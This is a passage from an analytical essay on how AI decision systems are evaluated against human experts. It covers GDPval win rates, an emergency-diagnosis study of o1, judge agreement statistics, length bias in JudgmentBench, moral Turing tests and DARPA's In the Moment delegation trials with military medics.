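Win rates on GDPval varied widely with file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons for PDFs, 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint presentations, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%.

One explanation is that Claude's overall score depended heavily on appearance. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. But they warn that the plain-text tasks tend to differ from those in other formats in both occupation and type of work. Testing the same task in several formats would better show how much the format matters.

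Formatting affected GPT-5's results. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its files as images and had it produce four versions and pick the best. The squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points. Some of that gain may reflect better content, but an organisation that only needs correct figures shouldn't assume that a 5-point lead on GDPval means better calculations.

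The tasks also leave out much of what professionals do before they start writing. Each one comes with its full context and allows a single attempt, with no chance to ask the client questions. Judges rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, for example by removing directions to certain data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

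GDPval excludes work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, private personal data, specialised company software or communication with other people. Many of its tasks also involve writing a document rather than making a decision. The concierge's guide, for instance, explains a procedure that the club has already chosen. A high win rate is good evidence that an AI can complete well-defined office work, but weaker evidence that it can decide what work needs doing.

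### The emergency cases

*Science* published the study by Brodeur and colleagues in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, dropping the word "superhuman" from the title. The published version covers 76 emergency cases. At triage, when a nurse first assesses how urgent a case is, OpenAI's o1 model listed a correct or near-correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two doctors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. A diagnosis counted wherever it appeared in the list of five, so these figures don't measure how often the first suggestion was right.

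The 12-point lead over the better doctor amounts to nine patients. If the two scores were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 15 points either way. It may be narrower because everyone assessed the same patients. Two doctors are also a very small human baseline.

The preprint has slightly different figures, based on 79 cases, and gives results for two later stages.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
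|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

o1's lead over Doctor 1 shrank from about 11 points to 4 as more information became available. The lead was largest at the start, when a doctor at the bedside could learn the most by examining the patient or asking questions.

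Brodeur and colleagues checked the blinding by asking both judges to guess the source of each list. Judge A chose "can't tell" for 83.5% of lists and guessed correctly for 14.8%. Judge B chose "can't tell" for 84.6% and guessed correctly for 2.7%. The researchers conclude that the blinding worked, and it evidently did for most lists.

If these are percentages of all lists, Judge A guessed wrong for only 1.7% and was right about 90% of the time when making a guess. Judge B was right only about 18% of the time. Chance would give about 50%, so some lists probably still contained clues, which Judge B may have interpreted backwards.

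This leak is unlikely to explain the whole result. If both judges had favoured lists they thought were the AI's, Judge A's bias would have helped the AI, but Judge B's would mostly have hurt it. The judges also scored each list against a final diagnosis they had established from the full medical record, which depends less on taste than judging which list is better. Recalculating the scores using only the lists for which both judges answered "can't tell" would be a useful extra check.

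The main objection concerns the task. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, criticises a press release for claiming that the AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. He argues that the task was to write a second opinion, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". The doctors in the comparison also had only the records to work from.

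Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this. They call the emergency experiment a "proof-of-concept" and note that emergency department decisions often concern urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next, rather than the exact diagnosis. They also acknowledge that the study covers only internal and emergency medicine and tests the model without a doctor working alongside it, and they call for trials in real care. These limits are hard to reconcile with the preprint's claim of superhuman performance in "management reasoning", which means deciding what to do next.

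In the same collection of reactions, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that the study doesn't analyse where the model fails, so its errors could be concentrated among older patients or those who speak little English. With 76 patients, most such groups would be too small to check for this.

Another experiment by Brodeur and colleagues comes closer to testing decisions. On questions about what to do next in five written cases, an earlier version of the model, o1-preview, had a median score of 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources. But the doctors' scores came from a previous study, and the judges in the new one graded only the model's answers, so they could hardly have been blind to the source.

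## What judges measure when the criteria are vague

When evaluators ask judges only which of two decisions is better, the win rate averages the judges' different standards, so it depends on who the judges are as well as on the decisions.

Suppose an AI always writes longer treatment plans than the doctors it competes with, and the plans are otherwise equally good. If 60% of the judges value thoroughness and 40% value brevity, the AI wins 60% of comparisons. It would win only 30% with the same plans if 30% of the judges valued thoroughness and 70% valued brevity.

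Real judges apply their standards less strictly. If a share s of the panel values thoroughness, and these judges choose the AI's plan with probability t while the others choose it with probability b, the win rate is

W = st + (1 − s)b.

Suppose an AI wins 80% of comparisons among judges who value thoroughness and 25% among the other judges. It wins 58% overall when 60% of the panel values thoroughness, but about 42% when only 30% does. A reader who sees only the 58% can't tell whether most judges slightly prefer the AI or two groups disagree. Evaluators can find out by asking judges what they value before showing them any answers, and reporting a win rate for each group.

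Taking a majority vote on each case hides how divided the judges are. If 60% of potential judges prefer the AI's plan in each case, a majority of three judges drawn at random will choose it 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven 75% of the time. With a large enough panel, the AI would win almost every case, even though 40% of judges prefer the doctor's plan. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) prove that majority votes can distort scores like this when a question has no single right answer. They advise scoring a system against one rater at a time and averaging the scores.

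### Carelessness, missing information and values

Judges can disagree for at least three reasons. In the pneumonia case, one doctor might misread a dose. Another might assume that the patient lives alone and couldn't manage a complicated plan at home. A third might accept more side effects than her colleagues would for a slightly better chance of survival. These disagreements need different remedies, and evaluators can run small experiments to tell them apart.

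To detect carelessness, evaluators show each judge some of the same pairs of plans again a few weeks later, in a new order. A judge who slips at random on 10% of verdicts will agree with herself 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and equally often with another such judge who has identical standards. If judges with this slip rate agree with each other on only 60% of pairs, carelessness can't explain all of their disagreement, because without any slips they would still agree on only about 66%. A judge who changes her mind may also have found the two plans equally good, so evaluators should ask how close each decision was.

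Evaluators can test whether judges disagree because they lack information by adding facts to a random half of the cases, such as the patient's other drugs and who looks after her at home. They can then test whether judges apply different standards by stating a criterion, such as the better chance of survival at 30 days. Suppose agreement rises from 60% to 63% with the extra facts, and to 80% when evaluators also state the criterion. If carelessness limits agreement to 82%, most of the disagreement not due to carelessness came from different standards.

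*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* similarly distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. More context helps with ambiguity, but a vague concept has to be defined.

Judges can agree when given a clear criterion even if it is the wrong one. A doctor who cares most about whether the patient can live independently may follow an instruction to judge treatment plans by survival and still think the chosen plan is worse. The judges' verdicts may then match even though they disagree about which criterion to use. If agreement stays low even with a clear criterion, the judges may disagree about a fact, such as how well a drug works, and outcome data would be more useful than another panel.

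### Correcting agreement for chance

Two judges who both usually choose the AI will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two doctors each judge the same 100 pairs.

| | Doctor B chooses AI | Doctor B chooses human |
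|---|---|---|
| Doctor A chooses AI | 50 | 20 |
| Doctor A chooses human | 10 | 20 |

Doctors A and B agree on 70 of 100 pairs, so p_o = 0.70. Doctor A chooses the AI 70% of the time and Doctor B 60%. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose the AI in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases and both choose the human in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so p_e = 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. The same calculation gives roughly 0.4 for GDPval's judges.

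Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are. If both doctors chose the AI in 85 of 100 cases, both chose the human in 5, and they disagreed about the other 10, with each choosing the AI in half of those, they would agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.44. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table of verdicts alongside the coefficient. *Krippendorff's alpha* also corrects for chance agreement and can be used for larger panels in which not everyone judges every case.

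High agreement doesn't show that the judges are right. Judges who all choose the longer answer will always agree, whatever the answers contain. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five AI judges scored two AI coaches for dental hygiene students on seven measures, and one coach led in 29 of the 35 comparisons. But part of that lead came from answers by the other coach that were cut off. DeShong and colleagues did not count the lead as a reliable difference, and they warn that AI judges can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias.

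### Cases with more than one defensible answer

Some disagreement between judges arises because they have to pick one answer when they would accept either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task *indeterminate* when an item can have several correct ratings. It compares a *forced choice*, where the rater picks one option, with a *response set*, where the rater marks every reasonable option.

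Suppose 100 doctors compare an AI's plan with a colleague's shorter one. Thirty would accept only the AI's plan, 20 only the colleague's and 50 either. If every doctor must choose one, and four in five of those who would accept either pick the longer plan, the AI's plan gets 70% of the votes. If four in five pick the shorter plan, it gets 40%. A preference about length that has little to do with medicine can therefore make one of two nearly equal plans look clearly better. With response sets, where doctors mark every plan they find acceptable, 80% accept the AI's plan and 70% accept the colleague's in both cases.

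Guerdan and colleagues express this as

O = FEθ,

where θ describes which options people would consider reasonable on careful reflection, E describes their slips, and F describes how they choose when several options seem reasonable. The forced choices that evaluators observe are O. In the example, nobody slips and θ is 30%, 20% and 50%, so the whole difference between a 70% and a 40% win rate comes from F.

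Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal θ, even if no judge makes a mistake, unless the form has a separate option for every set of answers a judge might accept. When judges compare two plans, evaluators could add the option "either is acceptable" and tell judges to choose it whenever it is true. This option differs from a tie because a judge may consider both plans acceptable and still prefer one.

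Guerdan and colleagues' case study on toxic online comments shows how much this can matter. They looked for the AI judge that best matched human decisions about which comments to remove, but their data combined the ratings "not toxic" and "hard to say". Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out best by the usual measure, which is agreement with the option most raters chose when they had to pick one. It was the best choice if none of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. If 30% of them would have, Claude matched human decisions on only 55% of comments, while another of the five AI judges could match 84%. The 30% is an assumption, because nobody had asked the raters, and the AI judges in the study are now old.

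The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* extends the work to 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. AI judges selected with standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The research is about choosing AI judges, but the same problem affects human judges of treatment plans whenever several plans are defensible.

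### How many human raters a system is worth

When experts disagree with each other, even an excellent system will often contradict the expert judging it. The system's agreement score therefore needs to be compared with human scores. Resnick and colleagues propose *rater equivalence*, the number of human raters whose combined judgement would score as well as the system.

To find how many experts it takes to predict another expert's ratings as well as the system does, evaluators need several independent expert ratings for each case. They set one expert's ratings aside and measure how well the system predicts them. They then combine the ratings of one, two, three or more of the other experts and measure how well each panel predicts the same ratings. They repeat this with different experts held out, average the results and find the panel size whose score matches the system's.

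Suppose experts are deciding whether to admit patients to hospital, and in each case 80% of them would make the same choice. One expert then agrees with another 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two experts who toss a coin when they disagree also match another expert 68% of the time, and a majority vote of three does so 73.8% of the time. A system that does so 72% of the time is about 70% of the way from the two-expert score to the three-expert score, so its rater equivalence is 2.7. Always choosing the majority view would match individual experts only 80% of the time, so the system's 72% should be compared with a maximum of 80% rather than 100%.

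A weak method of combining the human ratings makes the human panels look worse and the system look better. Resnick and colleagues estimate the probability of the next expert's verdict from the pattern of earlier ones, and prove that this is the best available method under a common scoring rule. The people on their panels judge separately, so a rater equivalence of 2.7 doesn't mean that the system matches three doctors who discuss the patient.

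The measure also rewards a system for sharing the experts' mistakes. If radiologists regularly overlook the same kind of tumour, a system that overlooks it too will predict their verdicts very well. Resnick and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to use the biopsy or the eventual outcome where one is available. If a correct answer exists but nobody can check it, a larger panel doesn't guarantee a better evaluation. Resnick and colleagues show that a panel of three can rank two systems in the wrong order when a single rater would have ranked them correctly.

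### Rubrics against preferences

An obvious remedy for vague criteria is a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with pairwise preferences, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers under instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The lawyers scored the answers with an expert-written rubric for some tasks and compared them in pairs for others.

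| | Rubrics | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended ordering | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual comparisons that matched the intended ordering | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the lawyers' ranking matched the intended one, and −1 means it was the reverse. The correlation of 0.908 makes individual lawyers look more reliable than they were, because it pools about 17 verdicts on each comparison. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the answer from the higher level, a majority of 17 lawyers will choose it about 93% of the time.

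The rubrics did badly mainly because they rarely separated the answers. When two answers were compared on a single criterion, they received the same points about three quarters of the time. More raters would not necessarily have helped, since they would make the average rubric score more precise without changing what earns points. Different rubrics might have done better.

Yang and colleagues still see a use for rubrics because, unlike a bare preference, a rubric explains the verdict by showing where an answer gained or lost points. They suggest that future work could give judges the criteria as a guide before they compare answers. *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*, by Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues, proposes another option for tasks without a clear correct answer. An AI or a human expert, chosen at random, produces a solution, and a lead expert who doesn't know the source accepts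 or rejects it under written guidelines. Comparing acceptance rates shows whether the AI and the human experts each meet a stated standard, which a win rate doesn't show.

### What the intended ordering means

JudgmentBench's "intended ordering" ranks answers by how good Claude was told to make them. Yang and colleagues defined quality this way so that the definition wouldn't come from either of the methods they were comparing. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences between the answers realistic, but nobody checked whether the answers meant to be excellent would have served clients better.

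The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs, and "excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones. A judge who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended ordering far more often than the lawyers did.

Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to return and judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. This time, Claude had rewritten the weaker answer so that it was longer than the "excellent" one, which stayed the same. The win rate of the "excellent" answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers estimate the role of length with a simple model, in which L is the effect of being longer and Q is the effect of everything else:

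before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original 20-point advantage. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share that remains after removing the effect of length.

Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions, and the rewriting may have changed more than length. But the size of the gap in length made little difference. In the original comparisons, the higher-level answer won 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If the lawyers had been rewarding additional content, the win rate would probably have risen more as the gap grew, which suggests that many simply favoured the longer answer.

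The results by experience are also evidence against treating the intended ordering as true quality. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years' experience agreed with it in 74.3% of comparisons, but those with at least 20 years agreed in only 55.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, as a judge, agreed in 89.0%. If the ordering measured legal quality, the most senior lawyers would be among the worst judges of it, and an AI would be better than every group of lawyers. Senior lawyers may instead care less about length. However, only seven lawyers had at least 20 years' experience, so the difference could be due to chance.

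The lawyers' agreement with one another was also low. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task made the same choice 55.3% of the time. If they had judged independently, each choosing the higher level 66.9% of the time, they would have agreed 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). So there is little sign that the lawyers shared a standard beyond a general preference for the higher level. But they usually saw different versions of the answers, so this is not a clean test of agreement about the same text.

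The high correlation shows that preferences tracked what Claude's instructions had changed. The study had no independent measure of good legal advice, so it doesn't show whether lawyers' preferences track that too.

### Polish and confidence

Other features of style influence verdicts. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the lawyers' choices from surface features alone, such as overall length, sentence length, reading difficulty and the number of headings and list items. Their model scored 0.67 on tasks it hadn't seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GDPval's win rates also differed widely between file formats, though the tasks in each format differed too.

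AI judges can overrate work that looks competent. Language models that grade the work of others, known as *LLM-as-a-Judge* systems, are popular because they are cheap. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested one as a grader of a written exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal. Several language models took the exam, and GPT-4o graded their work after being given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its marks for language and style were broadly similar to the human examiners', but it gave far higher marks for legal reasoning and the use of legal provisions. It also missed many of the errors the examiners noted and gave similar marks to work of very different quality. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be stricter.

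*Who's Your Judge?* (2025) trained a detector to distinguish AI judges' verdicts from human ones, and used it to measure biases in the AI judges, including biases related to length, complexity and confidence. Because these findings concern AI judges, they don't show how much human experts reward an answer for sounding confident.

There is better evidence that people respond to a written justification. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran an experiment in which 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. Some received only pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, and others also received reasons. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. On objective criteria, the reasons made no significant difference, and experts responded the same way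 as non-experts. The experiment tested advice rather than blind judging, but it suggests that persuasive writing has the most influence when judges have no facts to check it against.

Evaluators can measure how length and expressed certainty affect the results of their own tests. If the AI usually writes more, they can ask it for shorter answers to a random half of the cases and compare the win rates. They can also rewrite a sample of answers to sound more or less certain without changing the recommendation. A large change in the win rate means the original result depended heavily on presentation.

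### Moral judgement

Moral decisions are the hardest case because people disagree about the standards themselves. Suppose only one intensive-care bed is left. An AI recommends the younger patient because she has more years to gain, and a doctor recommends the patient who arrived first. Judges who see both recommendations will mostly report which principle they favour. They will still bring their own principles to the question if they are asked instead who they would delegate the decision to.

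The meaning of the win rate depends partly on whether moral questions have correct answers beyond what people think. If they don't, the share of people who approve of a recommendation is a reasonable measure, provided that the panel represents those the decision affects. If they do, the panel's judgments are only a proxy for those answers. Resnick and colleagues' results then apply, and no panel size guarantees the right ranking.

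A *moral Turing test* adapts the imitation game to this subject by having people compare moral answers from humans and machines. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) is a recent example of the approach. Critics have questioned the whole idea, among them Arnold and Scheutz in an article entitled *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016). One argument against such tests works whatever theory of ethics one holds:

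1. A moral Turing test measures how judges react to a system's answers.
2. Judges can react favourably to things that don't make a decision right, such as length, fluent writing or agreement with their own views.
3. A system can therefore pass although its decisions are bad.
4. Trusting a system with new decisions requires some knowledge of how it will decide them, and its stated reasons may not be what produced its answers.
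5. Passing the test is therefore not enough to justify trusting the system with moral decisions.

The evidence on length and written reasons supports the second premise, although it comes from legal work and the screening of proposals rather than moral dilemmas. On the fourth premise, Lane and colleagues point out that a language model's rationale is a plausible story that fits its recommendation, and shouldn't be mistaken for an account of how the model reached it. An AI might say it chose the younger patient because of the years she stands to gain, when an irrelevant detail in the notes had decided the choice. Evaluators could expose this by changing that detail and asking again, but not by reading the explanation.

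Judging a machine by its answers and stated reasons has the same limits as judging a person that way. Nobody can inspect a doctor's brain, and doctors also invent reasons after the fact. Hospitals still appoint members of ethics committees based on what they say and how they have behaved. Inspecting a machine's design wouldn't settle the matter either, since somebody would still have to decide which principles the design should follow. A blind test at least prevents judges from rejecting a good answer merely because a machine wrote it.

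This reply shows that moral Turing tests can be useful, but not that passing one is sufficient. A hospital usually knows much more about a doctor than a few written answers, including years of conduct in cases that nobody chose as a test. Developers also commonly train language models on human preferences between pairs of answers. A system trained to win approval may win it in a moral Turing test for the same reasons it does elsewhere, so approval is weaker evidence of good judgement for such a system than for a person.

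Evaluators can make the test more informative by varying the justification separately from the decision. For the intensive-care case, an editor could write a short and a long justification for each recommendation, and different judges could see different combinations. If the AI's recommendation wins only when it has the longer justification, the judges preferred the writing. If it wins with either, they probably agree with the principle behind it. Evaluators could then change details that shouldn't matter, such as the patients' names or the order in which the notes describe them, and check whether the AI applies that principle consistently.

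## Testing whom people would delegate to when no answer is right

Some decisions have no reference standard, because experts disagree about what to do even when they agree on every fact. In the Moment (ITM), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, is probably the fullest attempt to evaluate decision systems in such cases. It deals mainly with battlefield triage, in which a medic with too little time and equipment has to choose whom to treat first. The programme's long-term goal, according to its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (DARPA, 2022), is software that can make these choices without human supervision.

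Organisations usually decide whether to trust software by looking at its error rate, but triage decisions may have no right answer against which to count errors. DARPA therefore proposed basing trust on whether the software shares the priorities and habits of people whom the military already trusts with such decisions. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme's manager, Turek (2024), defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the system.

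The idea comes from medical imaging, according to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. ITM similarly checks whether an algorithm's priorities fall within the range of experts' priorities.

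### The 2022 design

The plan has six steps:

1. Researchers choose *attributes*, which are tendencies that shape a person's decisions, such as willingness to take risks.
2. A reference group of perhaps three to five experts answers triage questions designed to reveal these attributes. They answer separately and don't have to agree.
3. The algorithm answers the same questions, and researchers calculate an *alignment score* from 0 (no match with the experts) to 1 (a full match).
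4. Developers supply an aligned algorithm and a baseline algorithm that has no knowledge of the attributes.
5. An experienced human makes the same decisions, as a control.
6. Triage professionals see all the decisions without knowing who or what made them, and choose which decision-maker they would delegate to.

The baseline can be the aligned algorithm with the attributes switched off. If professionals prefer the aligned version, the reason is probably its priorities rather than better medical knowledge or writing. An ordinary head-to-head test can't separate these causes. The reference group of three to five people is a weaker part of the design, because it is too small to show how experts in general differ.

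Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe one way to calculate alignment. They represent a person's choices as a probability distribution P and the system's as Q, and measure the distance between them with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2.

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. As a simplified example, suppose a medic choosing between two options picks the one that saves more lives 80% of the time. A system that does so 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.03, and one that does so 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.28. Subtracting these from 1 would give alignment scores of 0.97 and 0.72. Such a score isn't a percentage of agreement, since even the system with the opposite tendency to the medic would score 0.72.

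The software company Kitware built some of the algorithms. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains that a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula then picks the option closest to the target. *ALIGN* (2025) sets priorities through the prompt. In one example, involving a thief and a person who tried to stop him, researchers set the system to give great weight to what people deserve, and it treated the second person first because of his greater "moral merit".

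DARPA set preliminary targets for two phases.

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' preference for the aligned algorithm over the baseline | 60% | 85% in the table, 80% in the text |
| Correlation between alignment scores and trust ratings | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Whose attributes the algorithm must match | The largest cluster of experts | One individual |

The table and text in the call for proposals differ without explanation, but Kitware later gives the second target as 85%. DARPA based its delegation targets on research into how accurately nurses perform triage. This is an odd source for a programme about decisions with no right answer, since measuring accuracy requires right answers. Reaching 85% therefore doesn't mean that a system is good enough to use.

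### What the military medics chose

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present results for 64 military medical staff. They had recruited 75, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. The experiment used four attributes:

- **Merit focus:** how much a casualty's responsibility for the situation affects their priority.
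- **Affiliation focus:** how far the medic favours casualties with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
- **Personal safety:** how much weight the medic gives to staying out of danger.
- **Search or stay:** whether the medic looks for more casualties or keeps treating the ones already found.

McVay and colleagues first measured each participant's priorities. They then showed the participant decisions by an aligned AI (one with similar priorities), an AI with very different priorities, and a baseline. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned AI in 85% of decisions, which matches the higher of DARPA's two figures.

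The analysis of delegation covers four observations from each of 64 participants, 256 in all. If these were independent choices, the margin of error on the 85% would be about 4 points either way. If each participant always chose the same way, it would be about 9 points. McVay and colleagues don't explain why 11 of the 75 recruits are missing from the analysis. If all 11 had always chosen the baseline, the recruits would still have chosen the aligned system about 73% of the time.

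Trust ratings show a much weaker pattern. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the system matched people on a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched them on several. The first figure means that alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22²). DARPA wanted a correlation of 0.5 by the second phase. Its target uses a slightly different kind of correlation, but that probably doesn't explain so large a shortfall.

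Both results can hold because people differ in how much they trust anyone. Suppose 60 medics rate their trust in two systems on a seven-point scale. Each medic's average across the two systems falls between 1.5, for the most suspicious, and 6.5, for the most trusting, and these averages are evenly spread. Fifty-one medics rate the aligned system one point higher than the baseline, and nine do the reverse. If each medic delegates to the system they rated higher, 85% choose the aligned system. But the correlation between alignment and trust is only about 0.20, because most of the variation in ratings comes from differences between medics.

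McVay and colleagues don't state whether their correlation already adjusts for such differences. If it does, something else must be part of the explanation. For example, people may notice differences more easily when they compare two systems directly.

The 85% also doesn't measure how many participants would delegate at all. In the imagined example, the ten most suspicious medics rate one system 1 and the other 2, so they probably wouldn't hand a casualty to either. Evaluators should therefore add the option "neither, I would decide myself".

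Earlier rounds of ITM produced less consistent results. Cohn and colleagues tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors and nurses, using two other attributes, the importance of saving as many lives as possible and of survivors' quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers then shortened the scenarios, added scores for the severity of injuries and showed participants the options the AI had rejected. In the next round, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the number of lives, but not for quality of life. It predicted them for both attributes only after the researchers changed how they scored alignment and reanalysed the same data.

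A scoring method adopted after a disappointing result needs a test on new data. The later experiment with 64 participants makes the general link between alignment and delegation more credible, but it used different attributes, so it doesn't confirm the result for quality of life. The link is also the main finding of the journal article *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025).

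### The British trials

In October 2025 Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials using ITM's methods in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers measured participants' priorities, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities did or did not match the participant's. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and considered whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it. The researchers told them only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

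This question is closer to a real delegation decision than a forced choice between two algorithms, because participants can refuse. Not telling participants that a decision-maker is an AI also helps show whether shared priorities matter in themselves.

A blind test is less useful for predicting what medics will do in the field, where they will know they are dealing with software. Earlier research doesn't show whether knowing this would make them more or less willing to delegate. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which people preferred humans to make life-and-death decisions and another in which they were more willing to delegate to an AI. Evaluators could measure the effect by revealing the source of the decisions at the end and asking the same question again.

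Dstl's account, published in March 2026, contains no results. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way.

### What the 85% is evidence for

The 85% figure comes from a comparison of two algorithms. DARPA's plan included a human control, but McVay and colleagues report no test in which participants chose between the aligned system and a human. The reported results therefore don't show whether participants would have preferred the aligned system to an experienced colleague.

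Researchers also matched the aligned system to each participant, so the figure isn't the win rate of a single system. A medic who focuses on merit and one who ignores it would have seen different systems, both counted as "aligned". An army that installed one system for everybody should expect a lower win rate. For example, if half its medics shared the system's priorities and chose it over the baseline 85% of the time, while the other half chose it 30% of the time, the overall rate would be 57.5%.

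A delegation test mainly measures similarity to the judge. It shows that people prefer decisions like their own, but it doesn't measure whether more casualties survive. Smith and colleagues provide some evidence that this preference doesn't require medical knowledge. They gave triage scenarios to 263 members of the public with no medical training, who then rated their trust in an artificial decision-maker. The study counted the decision-maker as aligned if it had made the same choice as the participant in a similar case.

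When a decision-maker made the same choice as a participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.27 across the groups, similar to the 0.22 among military staff. Agreement raised trust even though these participants had little basis for judging whether a treatment decision was medically sound. It might also raise trust among trained medics, although they would probably notice dangerous mistakes that the public would miss.

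Smith and colleagues also tested whether explanations affected trust. Trust was somewhat lower when the decision-maker gave none, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). They conclude that explanations helped most when the decision-maker agreed with the participant, but their estimates point slightly the other way and are too uncertain to support either conclusion.

### Why similarity can still matter

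A defender of the test could reply that it is reasonable to look for similarity when values conflict. Someone choosing a relative to make medical decisions for her if she falls unconscious will want a person who shares her views on life support. A relative with excellent medical judgement but opposite values could keep her alive in a state she would have refused. Similarly, if two casualties have equal chances and the medic has to choose on some other ground, a good delegate is partly one that would choose on the same ground as the person delegating.

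This reply is sound for the part of a decision that depends on values, but most triage decisions also depend on facts. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue that a rational delegator weighs shared values against how accurate the delegate's beliefs are and what actions the delegate can take, so a delegate with somewhat different values can still be the better choice.

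In a hypothetical set of 100 triage decisions, 60 depend on priorities and 40 on medical facts, such as which casualty will bleed to death first. The table shows how many each system gets right by the medic's standards.

| | System A, closer to the medic's priorities | System B, better at medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about priorities (60) | 54 | 42 |
| Decisions about medical facts (40) | 24 | 38 |
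| Total | 78 | 80 |

The medic does better by delegating to B. If mistakes about bleeding lead to more deaths than disagreements about priorities, B's advantage is larger than the totals show. But a delegation test could easily favour A. In one of Dstl's examples, the casualties have comparable injuries and different military backgrounds. This isolates the medic's priorities well but removes the medical differences that would show B's strength. Evaluators should therefore test medical competence separately, using cases that have a reference standard, and run the delegation test only on systems that pass.

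Herrmann and colleagues also distinguish delegating one kind of decision from delegating every kind. To delegate every kind, a person needs nearly perfect agreement with the system's values and complete confidence in its beliefs. A match on four attributes in triage therefore doesn't justify letting the same system decide on evacuation routes or the use of weapons.

### Whose priorities should count

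The life-support example works because the woman's choice of delegate mainly affects her own care, whereas a medic's choice affects other people. Affiliation focus shows this difficulty most clearly.

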